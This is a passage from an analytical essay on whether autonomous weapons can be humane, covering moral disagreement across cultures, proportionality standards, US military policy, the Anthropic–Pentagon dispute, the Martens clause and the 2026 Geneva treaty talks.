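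That still covers many attacks, and commanders can't put off a decision as easily as a professor can suspend judgement. If a commander holds fire because experts disagree, the headquarters may go on directing attacks that also kill people. The epistemic version of the argument is therefore a good reason to be humble about close cases, but not to doubt that anything is inhumane. Philosophers also disagree about conciliationism itself, so by its own standard, anyone who accepts it should be less confident that it is true.

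### The same doubt applies to soldiers

If humaneness is impossible to determine, it is impossible to determine for people as well as machines. Nobody could establish that a weapon is humane or inhumane, that soldiers are humane, or that soldiers are more humane than weapons. Nobody could say that a course in battlefield ethics had made a brigade more humane, or that a camp that feeds its prisoners is more humane than one that starves them.

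The objection also undermines the argument that machines can't make humane decisions because they don't understand or care about people. Critics who make this argument rely on a standard of humaneness too, and people disagree about it. If disagreement prevents anyone from establishing a standard, these critics can't establish theirs either.

Umbrello and colleagues treat moral disagreement as a reason to doubt human decision-makers. They cite a survey of philosophers in which about 25% were deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they have good results. About 23% were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and 18% were virtue ethicists, who ask what a person of good character would do. Each theory has well-known problems. For example, a strict deontologist might have to tell a Nazi soldier the truth about who is hiding in the basement. They conclude that, even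 in a combat zone, people can hardly claim the moral authority to decide whether someone else may live.

The survey is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion because it concerns disagreement between theories, not cultures, and people with different theories often agree about particular cases. A deontologist, a consequentialist and a virtue ethicist would all condemn a guard who shot a prisoner for fun, though for different reasons. The conclusion would also undermine Umbrello and colleagues' own argument, because humans would still have to decide which rules to give the machines.

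A more careful critic could say that because armies already use soldiers, people who want to replace them with autonomous weapons should first show that the weapons are humane. This is sensible, and governments treat new medicines in much the same way. But a medical regulator can ask for proof of safety only because it has some idea of what harm is and what evidence would be enough. If no evidence could show that a weapon was humane, the demand for proof would amount to a ban, and the critic would have to defend the ban on other grounds.

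If neither side could use the word "humane", the critics' case would probably be weakened more than the armies' case. Governments would choose between soldiers and machines based on cost and military effectiveness, and many might choose machines.

### Can a code avoid imposing one culture's values?

The practical version of the argument is the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on any theory of moral truth. Engineers have to decide how a machine will behave even where people disagree. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, notes that many of the assumptions behind ethical theories reflect a particular cultural heritage. He says that choosing one of these theories for a machine is "already an act of domination by the programming authority".

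Umbrello and colleagues think engineers can avoid the choice by programming only the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Manufacturers wouldn't have to decide which values to program, and lawmakers wouldn't have to agree on a universal theory of morality. This would simplify international regulation, because states have already established the laws of war. They would prohibit any autonomous weapon that lacked this agreed moral programming or was worse than a human at judging targets.

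The proposal by Umbrello and colleagues is less neutral than it looks. Each military writes its own rules of engagement, so weapons from two countries could obey the same laws and still open fire in different circumstances. Umbrello and colleagues also acknowledge that designers always build some values into a technology, intentionally or not. For example, an engineer or commander has to decide how certain a recognition program must be before the weapon fires. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, but it doesn't specify a percentage of certainty.

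Some writers conclude that debates about morality should stay out of discussions about programming autonomous weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), takes almost the opposite view, placing ethics and social values, including cultural ones, close to the core of the policy debate. It warns that legal and technical discussions alone won't necessarily produce the wisdom that sound policy needs.

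Bellaby considers Arkin's similar suggestion that engineers could adapt the laws of war and the rules of engagement for machines. He thinks even this extensive body of law is arguably not detailed enough. It mostly limits what soldiers may do, and relies on a human to judge the threat and take responsibility for the decision.

Moral disagreement is a more serious problem for some rules than for others. The law fairly clearly forbids attacking someone who has surrendered, so the engineer's main problem is making the weapon recognise surrender. But to program the rule of proportionality, somebody has to choose numbers that the law doesn't give, and cultures and experts disagree most about those choices.

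Bellaby finds the same difficulty in choosing the principles a more independent machine might start from. Nearly everyone might accept "do no harm" or a right to life. But a machine that protected only people's physical safety could do so by locking everyone up, so its designers would have to add liberty and privacy, and then decide how much each one matters. Each addition will bring more disagreement. Even a principle that sounds universal can be unacceptable to an army. Bellaby warns that if every life counts equally, the machine might calculate that killing its owners would do the least harm overall.

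All this supports Bellaby's claim that a programmer can't avoid making moral choices, but he doesn't conclude that humaneness is impossible to determine. He accepts that people can reach two different, legitimate answers in a grey area, but argues that somebody must take responsibility for the choice.

Armies also impose values when they use soldiers. Villagers can't choose the officer who decides how many of them it is worth killing to destroy a rocket launcher, and he may well come from another country. If engineers copy his limit into a weapon, that limit is no more foreign to the villagers than when he applied it himself.

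### Customs that a code can follow

Some cultural differences are fairly easy to accommodate. Sparrow says that the social understandings of the time partly determine what counts as humane treatment of a prisoner or desecration of a corpse. But he thinks the duty to treat even an enemy's corpse with respect is more fundamental and much less open to revision.

Herodotus told a story that fits this distinction. King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, how much he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers. They said that no sum would be enough. He then asked some Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, how much they would want to burn the bodies, and they were just as horrified. The two groups disagreed about what to do with a body, but both wanted to honour their parents.

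The First Geneva Convention deals with this kind of disagreement by requiring armies to bury the enemy's dead honourably and, if possible, according to the rites of their religion. A robot that recovered bodies could follow this rule by looking up the appropriate rites or asking a chaplain. So a single code doesn't have to impose one culture's customs, provided that people agree on the purpose of the rule and can find out which customs apply.

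This doesn't help much when the custom concerns how many civilians an army may kill. The villagers' culture and the attackers' culture may differ on the number, and neither side can treat it as just a local way of showing respect.

Sparrow also applies the idea of convention to the weapons themselves. He interprets public hostility to them as a belief that sending a robot to kill people shows deep disrespect, because it treats them "like vermin". He thinks this is enough to justify trying to ban them. The ICRC more cautiously calls polls a potential marker of the public conscience. But if disrespect depends on what people understand an act to express, it may vary from place to place. Most respondents in India supported the weapons in a 2020 poll, so using one might not express disrespect there.

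Opinion can also change. Sparrow compares the campaign against autonomous weapons to the early campaign against chemical weapons, which people came to regard as evil in themselves only after much argument. By the same reasoning, autonomous weapons could become respectable if people got used to them. But changing opinion doesn't make humaneness impossible to determine. If what counts as respect depends partly on custom, we can learn a good deal about it by asking people.

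### One code for a whole fleet

A government can copy a weapon's code into thousands of weapons, which it can't do with an officer's values. In a human army, many people make the contested choices. Some commanders would accept 30 civilian deaths to destroy a headquarters, and others would accept 200. If every weapon has the same limit, whoever set it has made that decision for the whole war.

Suppose an army has 100 chances to make much the same attack. Half of its commanders would approve and half would refuse, and one side must be wrong, but nobody knows which. If the army assigns the decisions to commanders at random, about 50 will be wrong, whichever side is right. If it programs one side's view into all its weapons, either none will be wrong or all 100 will. When each side is equally likely to be right, both methods average 50 wrong decisions, so the weapons are as humane as the commanders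 on average. But the army takes a much bigger risk with other people's lives by using them.

A badly chosen limit may also be harder to discover than a technical fault. If a drone mistakes a crop sprayer for a rocket launcher, the wreckage shows that something went wrong. If a weapon kills 100 civilians because its limit was 100, it has worked as its designers intended. Some human commanders would refuse to make the attack, and their refusals might lead a general to reconsider. Identical weapons would provide no such warning. However, lawmakers and judges can read a written limit and order the army to change it, if the government lets them see it, which they can't do with the limits that commanders keep in their heads.

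MacIntosh (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that uniformity is a virtue, because the rule of law is meant to have everyone live by the same principles, applied impartially. But human officials are biased, weak-willed and often tired. Programmers are fallible too, but they can work without the pressure of combat, have colleagues check for bias, and consult groups with different perspectives. MacIntosh concludes that the ideals behind the rule of law require us to automate its administration and enforcement as far as we can.

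He considers the objection that robots would have only a local conception of morality, such as the United States' rather than Iraq's. He replies that engineers could program rules for discovering the right rules, just as a constitution contains rules for making laws. There are only a few competing basic principles for explaining what is right, such as respecting natural rights or maximising happiness, and he thinks following any of them would mostly lead to the same behaviour. He hopes that philosophers will eventually unify all plausible moral intuitions in a "Theory of Moral Everything".

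This answer is very optimistic when applied to war. The principles MacIntosh lists may lead to the same conclusion about shooting prisoners, but they lead to different conclusions about killing some innocent people to save others, which commanders often have to consider. Somebody also has to choose the rules for discovering rules. MacIntosh says the laws of North American countries are a good first approximation of morality, because these countries are "well enough on the moral track". An Iraqi might reasonably object that this makes one culture's morality the standard for others.

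MacIntosh's suggestion for civil wars raises the same worry. If one side might use donated weapons for revenge, he thinks it could be more just to use autonomous weapons "programmed by us" instead. That might save many lives, and stopping a massacre is a good reason to impose a value. But a foreign power would still decide for both sides which attacks were acceptable, and people in the country would have no obvious way to challenge its decision.

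Another of his ideas could make a fleet less uniform. He imagines a mechanical judge that picks at random among the readings of the law that the parties propose, until it finds one it can support with statutes and earlier cases. He thinks its verdicts could be perfectly acceptable, since the law often allows more than one defensible answer. Engineers could similarly give each weapon a different limit within a defensible range, which would restore the variety found among human commanders.

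Most people would probably be appalled to learn that a family had died because of a random number, though which officer is on duty is also a matter of luck for the family. The main difference is that the officer can explain why he thought the attack was worth their deaths, and others can tell him he was wrong. Random limits would make the army's gamble less extreme, but nobody could give a reason for setting one weapon's limit at 80 and another's at 40.

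### Judgements that survive disagreement

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can often agree that one arrangement is more just than another without agreeing on what perfect justice would be. He used partial orderings, rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked. If several people rank the same options differently, we can make a partial ordering by keeping only the comparisons they all agree on.

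A simplified rule for air strikes shows how this might work. Let *A* be the military advantage that a commander expects from a strike, and *C* the number of civilians it will probably kill. A standard allows the strike if

*A* ≥ *w* × *C*

where *w* is the amount of advantage needed to justify each death. Suppose one culture sets *w* at 2 and another sets it at 5. The table shows what they would say about five strikes, with the advantage each standard requires in brackets.

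| Advantage (*A*) | Expected civilian deaths (*C*) | Standard with *w* = 2 | Standard with *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Allows (0) | Allows (0) |
| 10 | 1 | Allows (2) | Allows (5) |
| 10 | 3 | Allows (6) | Forbids (15) |
| 10 | 6 | Forbids (12) | Forbids (30) |
| 0 | 4 | Forbids (8) | Forbids (20) |

The two cultures disagree only about the strike that would kill three people, even though one values civilian lives two and a half times as highly as the other. If the advantage were 10, they would also disagree about strikes that would kill four or five. In general, they disagree when the advantage per expected death is at least 2 but less than 5.

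A weapon that carried out only the strikes that both standards allow would satisfy both. In this example, it would follow the stricter standard. People who prefer the looser one would have to forgo a strike they consider justified, which could be a serious loss if the target went on to kill their soldiers. But the weapon would not make any strike that their own standard forbids.

The method can also help when each culture favours its own people. Suppose two countries are at war, and each sets *w* at 5 for its own civilians and 1 for the other country's. Whichever country's civilians are in danger, one of the two standards requires an advantage of 5 per death. A weapon limited to strikes that both standards allow would therefore have to meet that requirement for both populations. Neither army would like this limit, but each country's civilians would be safer from the other's weapons.

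We can compare weapons with soldiers in a similar way. Suppose soldiers and two autonomous weapons carry out the same missions. Testers add up the military advantage each achieves (*A*) and the civilians each kills (*C*), then calculate a score of *A* − *w* × *C*, where *w* is the weight given to each civilian death.

| Force | Total advantage | Civilian deaths | Score if *w* = 2 | Score if *w* = 5 |
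|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 10 | 80 | 50 |
| Weapon X | 100 | 6 | 88 | 70 |
| Weapon Y | 90 | 6 | 78 | 60 |

Weapon X does better than the soldiers under any standard that gives civilian lives some weight, because it achieves the same advantage with fewer deaths. Weapon Y does better than the soldiers if *w* is 5 but worse if *w* is 2, so the partial ordering doesn't rank weapon Y against the soldiers. The objection to autonomous weapons holds only if every comparison is like this one. If a fair test ever produced a result like weapon X's, people would not need to agree on *w* to see that the weapon was more humane in outcome.

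The method gives less guidance when standards are further apart. The middle half of the academics set limits for the headquarters that ranged from 50 civilian deaths to 500. To satisfy all of them, a weapon could make the attack only if the expected number of deaths was 50 or fewer. They would all condemn the attack only if the expected number was more than 500. Including everyone else's answers would leave less agreement, because some experts would not have accepted any civilian deaths.

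A single strict standard can therefore rule out almost every strike. If the weapon also had to satisfy someone who forbids all strikes that are expected to kill civilians, only the first strike in the table would remain, and a pacifist would rule out that one too. Adding a very loose standard wouldn't change what the weapon is allowed to do. For example, someone who gives civilians no weight sets *w* at 0 and would allow all five strikes, even the one that kills four people for no advantage. Somebody therefore has to decide which standards count, and that is another moral choice. Sen's answer was roughly to count those that people can defend in open discussion with others who disagree, but such discussions don't usually take place between an army and the people it plans to attack.

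### When standards can't be put on one scale

The rule assumes that advantage and deaths are both numbers and that *w* can convert one into the other. If they have no common unit, as many philosophers think, it is not clear what an advantage of 10 means. Some of the comparisons would still hold. The strike with no advantage kills four people and gains nothing, and weapon X achieves exactly what the soldiers do while killing fewer civilians. But the verdict on the strike that would kill three depends entirely on the conversion.

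People can also agree on *w* but disagree about the facts. Suppose two officers both set *w* at 5 and consider the strike that would kill one civilian. One rates its advantage at 10 and approves. The other thinks the enemy will repair the damage by morning, rates the advantage at 4, and refuses. Their governments might mistake this for a cultural disagreement, although better intelligence could resolve it.

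Real standards may also differ in kind. The *Laws of Manu* forbid a warrior to strike a naked enemy, and no setting of *w* expresses that rule, because the rule protects a combatant and makes no exception for military advantage. A weapon can still follow such a rule if it holds fire whenever any standard forbids an attack. Combining standards in this way can make the weapon more cautious than any single standard requires. One culture might forbid strikes near shrines but tolerate more civilian deaths, while another ignores shrines and sets a lower limit on deaths. The weapon would have to avoid shrines and keep to the lower limit.

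Holding fire doesn't always satisfy everyone, because some standards require force. Suppose armed children attack a village that a robot is guarding. One culture says a guard must defend the villagers, and another says nobody may ever shoot a child. If the robot can't stop the attack without shooting, it will violate one standard or the other, and the engineers can't use a partial ordering to decide which one it should violate.

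There is also no overlap with the view that machines must never decide to kill people. Someone who holds this view might accept an autonomous weapon that attacks only missiles or unmanned vehicles. But if the weapon targets people, they will reject every attack it makes, even if *w* is a thousand and no civilians are nearby.

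## Whose standard would govern these weapons in practice?

For now, each country decides what its own autonomous weapons may do. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (December 2025) affirms that international humanitarian law applies to them, but no treaty deals with them specifically. How humanely a weapon operates therefore depends mostly on the government that owns it and the officers who use it, although some software companies have tried to add their own conditions.

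### Reviews, policies and orders

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Kate Conroy, who studies military uses of AI, told a Red Cross conference that strengthening these reviews would be the easiest way to make autonomous weapons comply with the law (Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

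A legal review can stop a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, but it doesn't assess whether soldiers would do the job more humanely. Suppose lawyers approve an anti-tank drone after tests in a desert. If a commander sends it over a farming town, it may mistake tractors for tanks, a risk the tests didn't cover. The lawyers can approve the drone on the condition that it stays away from towns, but they rely on commanders to comply.

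The Pentagon wants some reviews to go faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. It gives lawyers ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the necessary information, and tells commanders to consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. A fast review is easier to defend for these weapons than for weapons that attack people, because their targets are machines.

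The main American policy is the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but nobody has officially defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how the military uses the weapon. This vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers both a ship's defensive gun and a drone that hunts tanks, but makes it very hard for an outsider to show that a commander exercised too little judgment. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update that the White House ordered in 2026.

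In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of the military's unpublished guidance on choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The revision describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates each action to systems in which AI initiates actions while a person monitors them. It says that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the revision, because the official was describing current practice and the revision describes what may happen in future.

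Sometimes only an order keeps a person in control of a weapon. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether it attacked. An army could drop that requirement by changing its rules of engagement, perhaps overnight and in secret, without altering the drone. A weapon may therefore stop being humane when the orders governing its use change.

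The United States is reorganising its forces around autonomous weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials have since set deadlines for working out the details.

### Can a software company set the limits?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company later wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed in early 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk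 under two laws.

The company challenged both designations and has won one case so far. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), this ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in department work. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the designation depended on the company's conduct, not its motives. The judges decided whether the Pentagon could treat the company's restrictions as a security risk, and did not consider whether a weapon that used Claude would be humane.

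Anthropic's stated reason for its refusal is mostly about results. According to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*, the company says AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. A fair comparison with soldiers' performance could in principle address that objection. But Bloomberg reports that Anthropic also wanted humans to make the final decision to use force, and no improvement in reliability would satisfy that condition.

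The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight. The appeals court also took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. But a developer may know better than its customer how often its product fails, and nobody is obliged to build a weapon just because the law permits it.

Company terms are a weak protection. An army that dislikes one supplier's conditions can look for another supplier, train its own model or use software that anyone can download. Most small drones run image-recognition programs instead of large language models, and makers of general-purpose hardware have little control over where it ends up. Nvidia's modules, for example, have turned up in Russian drones. Conroy points out that private companies provide much of the data and communications that autonomous weapons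 need, yet the European Union's AI Act does not apply to military uses. If all the leading developers refused to supply software for autonomous weapons, they could probably delay some of these weapons, but they couldn't set a standard for the rest.

### What governments mean by a humane weapon

The United States has mostly argued from outcomes. At talks on these weapons in Geneva in 2021, its delegates pointed to benefits such as precision, according to Haber24's *BM Müzakereleri 'Katil Robotlar' Üzerine Müzakereleri Başlatmakta Başarısız Oldu*. A 2018 US paper for the same talks listed ways autonomous functions might protect civilians. For example, munitions could deactivate themselves if they missed their targets, software could give commanders a better picture of where civilians were, and robots could reduce the need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence.

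Most of these benefits don't require an autonomous weapon. A shell that deactivates itself after it misses is safer for farmers even if a person aimed it, and a map of civilian positions can help an officer as much as it helps a machine. The American case for letting weapons select their own targets depends on automatic targeting being more accurate, and nobody has yet published tests that show this.

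The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, prohibit those that target people directly, and restrict all others. The first prohibition is about humane conduct, since a commander cannot keep an attack within the law without a good idea of what the weapon will hit. The second has a similar purpose, because a machine may fail to recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering, but it also reflects the belief that a machine should not decide who dies.

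Conroy doubts that predictability matters much. She notes that armies may reasonably disagree about how predictable a weapon must be. She also argues that some of the most shocking harm to civilians in recent wars came from AI that did exactly what people asked of it. A ban on unpredictable weapons would not prevent such harm, but it would still stop a commander from releasing a weapon whose behaviour nobody understands.

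A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply because it depends on the target description the weapon uses, not on how well the weapon performs. A weapon that searches for tanks would remain legal, but one that searches for human shapes would not. The distinction matters less to a tank's crew, who would be killed either way, and engineers could turn one weapon into the other with new software. But the ban has an advantage over a proportionality rule because states wouldn't have to agree on how many civilian deaths a target is worth.

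The Holy See, which represents the Catholic Church in diplomacy, appeals to conscience. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and had earlier written that the human capacity for moral judgement is more than a set of algorithms. WFTV, a Florida television station, reports that Pope Leo XIV has also urged quick action. This position concerns humane motive, so a weapon that killed half as many civilians as human soldiers do would still be unacceptable.

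Non-Catholics hold this idea too. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Egypt's representative said in 2023 that nobody should leave a decision to kill or injure people entirely to an algorithm. Secular philosophers who object to machines killing people say much the same. Diplomats who use "humane" in different senses can misunderstand one another even when they share a moral tradition.

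### Can the Martens clause support a ban?

Campaigners for a treaty often use the language of the Martens clause. Stop Killer Robots, the alliance that wants a ban, says the "dictates of the public conscience are clear". The clause helps them in one respect because, as the ICRC explains, it prevents states from assuming they may do whatever no treaty explicitly forbids. A government therefore can't defend an autonomous weapon merely by pointing out that no treaty bans it.

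Saying that the clause itself bans the weapons is a much bigger step. In 1996 the International Court of Justice answered the General Assembly's question about whether using nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The court called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake. The clause is unlikely to settle whether a drone that might be more accurate than a soldier is lawful, since it did not settle that question for a bomb that can destroy a city.

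The clause has had more influence as a reason for writing new treaties. The ICRC called chemical weapons "barbaric" in 1918, and it appealed to the "conscience of humanity" in its campaign against blinding lasers. States banned those lasers in 1995, though soldiers' worries about their own eyes were also critical to the ban. More recently, 122 states adopted a treaty against nuclear weapons that calls their use abhorrent to the dictates of public conscience. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it, so it doesn't bind any government that could use them.

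Divided opinion makes the appeal to conscience harder, partly because the clause doesn't specify whose conscience counts. A lawyer could count people, who mostly opposed these weapons in a 2020 poll, though not in India. She could count governments instead, but then small states would outvote the countries that build the weapons. General opposition also may not amount to a dictate. Much of it seems to depend on a belief that the weapons make more mistakes, and if that belief proved false, the dictates of public conscience might change.

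The clause also mentions the principles of humanity, which don't depend on polls. A lawyer might argue that these principles forbid a weapon that can't recognise surrender, but she hardly needs the clause for that, because the rules on distinction and on people hors de combat already forbid attacks on those who surrender. She needs it for the argument from dignity, which no treaty covers and about which opinion is probably most divided.

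The Martens clause therefore gives states a reason to negotiate a ban, but it is a poor substitute for one. It would be most persuasive as an argument for a narrow ban, such as one on weapons whose effects nobody can predict. A government that thinks autonomous weapons can save civilians has its own reason to accept such a ban, because it can't show that an unpredictable weapon would save anyone.

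### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In 2023 states told the UN expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding (United Nations (2025)). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by then more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number had grown from just over 40 during one week of talks in March, when a group of African states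 joined.

The convention's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate, while HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that the United States suggested a five-year one.

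Russia did most to slow the conference. On the first day it objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which forced delegates to continue informally. It later demanded changes to parts of the draft report unrelated to autonomous weapons. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, by contrast, had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

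The delegates reached agreement early on 21 November. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so under the mandate states are to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Anews reports that the expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The Swiss president of the conference said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

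This goes slightly further than the previous mandate, because states have agreed to write the instrument itself and not just a list of what it might contain. But they must still reach consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

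Supporters have far more votes in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The committee's first resolution on these weapons won 164 votes in 2023, and its third won 156 in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Support has held fairly steady while the resolutions have become more demanding. The first only asked the UN secretary-general for a report.

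These resolutions aren't binding, and voting for one doesn't commit a state to accepting a treaty. Only about 100 states supported binding rules at the Geneva conference. Some of the gap arises because many UN members haven't joined the convention, but some governments evidently favor having an instrument more than they favor obeying it.

The majority could write a treaty elsewhere without the states that object, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less acceptable and discourage some companies from building them. But it would give no new legal protection to civilians in a war between two countries that had not joined.

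### Is the division about culture or military interest?

If cultures disagreed deeply about whether autonomous weapons can be humane, we might expect countries with similar cultures to take the same side. The table shows the positions of some countries at the Geneva conference, as reported by Antena 3, WFTV and The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

| Reported position | Countries |
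|---|---|
| Proposed negotiating binding rules | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama |
| Supported or were open to a new protocol | China, Iran, Ukraine |
| Preferred a non-binding agreement | France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, United Kingdom |
| Opposed binding commitments | Israel, Russia, United States |

The categories are rough. Antena 3 also says that European and NATO states in general were open to a protocol, which would include some of the states it lists as preferring a non-binding agreement. According to HeadTopics, France wanted to combine binding and non-binding rules.

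Neighbours provide the best comparison. Austria and Germany share a language and much of their history, as do Ireland and the United Kingdom, and Belgium has close cultural ties to France. Yet Austria, Ireland and Belgium proposed binding rules, while Germany, the United Kingdom and France, which have much larger arms industries, reportedly resisted them. The three other countries that opposed binding commitments have little in common culturally, but all are developing military AI and have recently fought wars.

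The proposers alone would be weaker evidence. All seven are historically Christian countries and none is a leading military power, so either culture or lack of military power could explain their position. The same is true of Latin America and the Caribbean, where more than 30 countries endorsed a call for a binding treaty in February 2023 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). These countries may share a regional tradition of disarmament, but few would have to give up any weapons. The African states that joined the call for negotiations in March 2026 are better evidence against a purely cultural explanation, since they are culturally distant from Austria and New Zealand.

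Military interest doesn't fully explain countries' positions either. Ukraine relies heavily on drones and has a strong reason to make them autonomous, but it was reportedly open to a protocol. China reportedly was too, although this may commit it to little. In 2018 it said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons but not their development, and it has since defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

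The 2023 committee vote contains more exceptions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution. Mali and Niger don't build autonomous weapons, but their military governments had grown close to Russia, so diplomatic loyalty is a likelier explanation than culture or weapons. Five of the eight countries that abstained have Muslim majorities: Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. But Egypt, which also has a Muslim majority, voted in favour, which weakens the case for a cultural pattern. India is the best evidence for a cultural explanation, since its government opposed the resolution and most Indians in the 2020 poll supported the weapons. But India also borders two nuclear-armed rivals, so security concerns could also explain its position.

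Governments can also change position much faster than cultures do. The United States neither opposed nor abstained on the 2023 resolution. In 2025 it was one of five countries to vote against a broader resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Differences between the resolutions may explain part of the change, but Americans had also elected a new president between the two votes.

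Interest can explain a country's position too easily. If a country opposes a treaty, we can say it wants to keep its weapons, and if it supports one, that it wants to restrain a rival. A proper test would measure each country's investment in autonomous weapons, its alliances and its cultural similarity to other countries before the votes, then see which best predicted how it voted. The lists from Geneva are too short and selective for that, but they suggest that a country's military position is a better guide than its culture to whether it wants binding rules.

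The deadlock in Geneva therefore gives little support to the objection that nobody can determine what is humane. Russia said in 2023 that it voted against the resolution because the text would undermine the work of the expert group, and in 2026 some states argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. Neither reason is about cultural differences over how to treat civilians. A government that expects to gain from autonomous weapons has a reason to resist a treaty even when most of its citizens dislike the weapons, as most Americans did in 2020.
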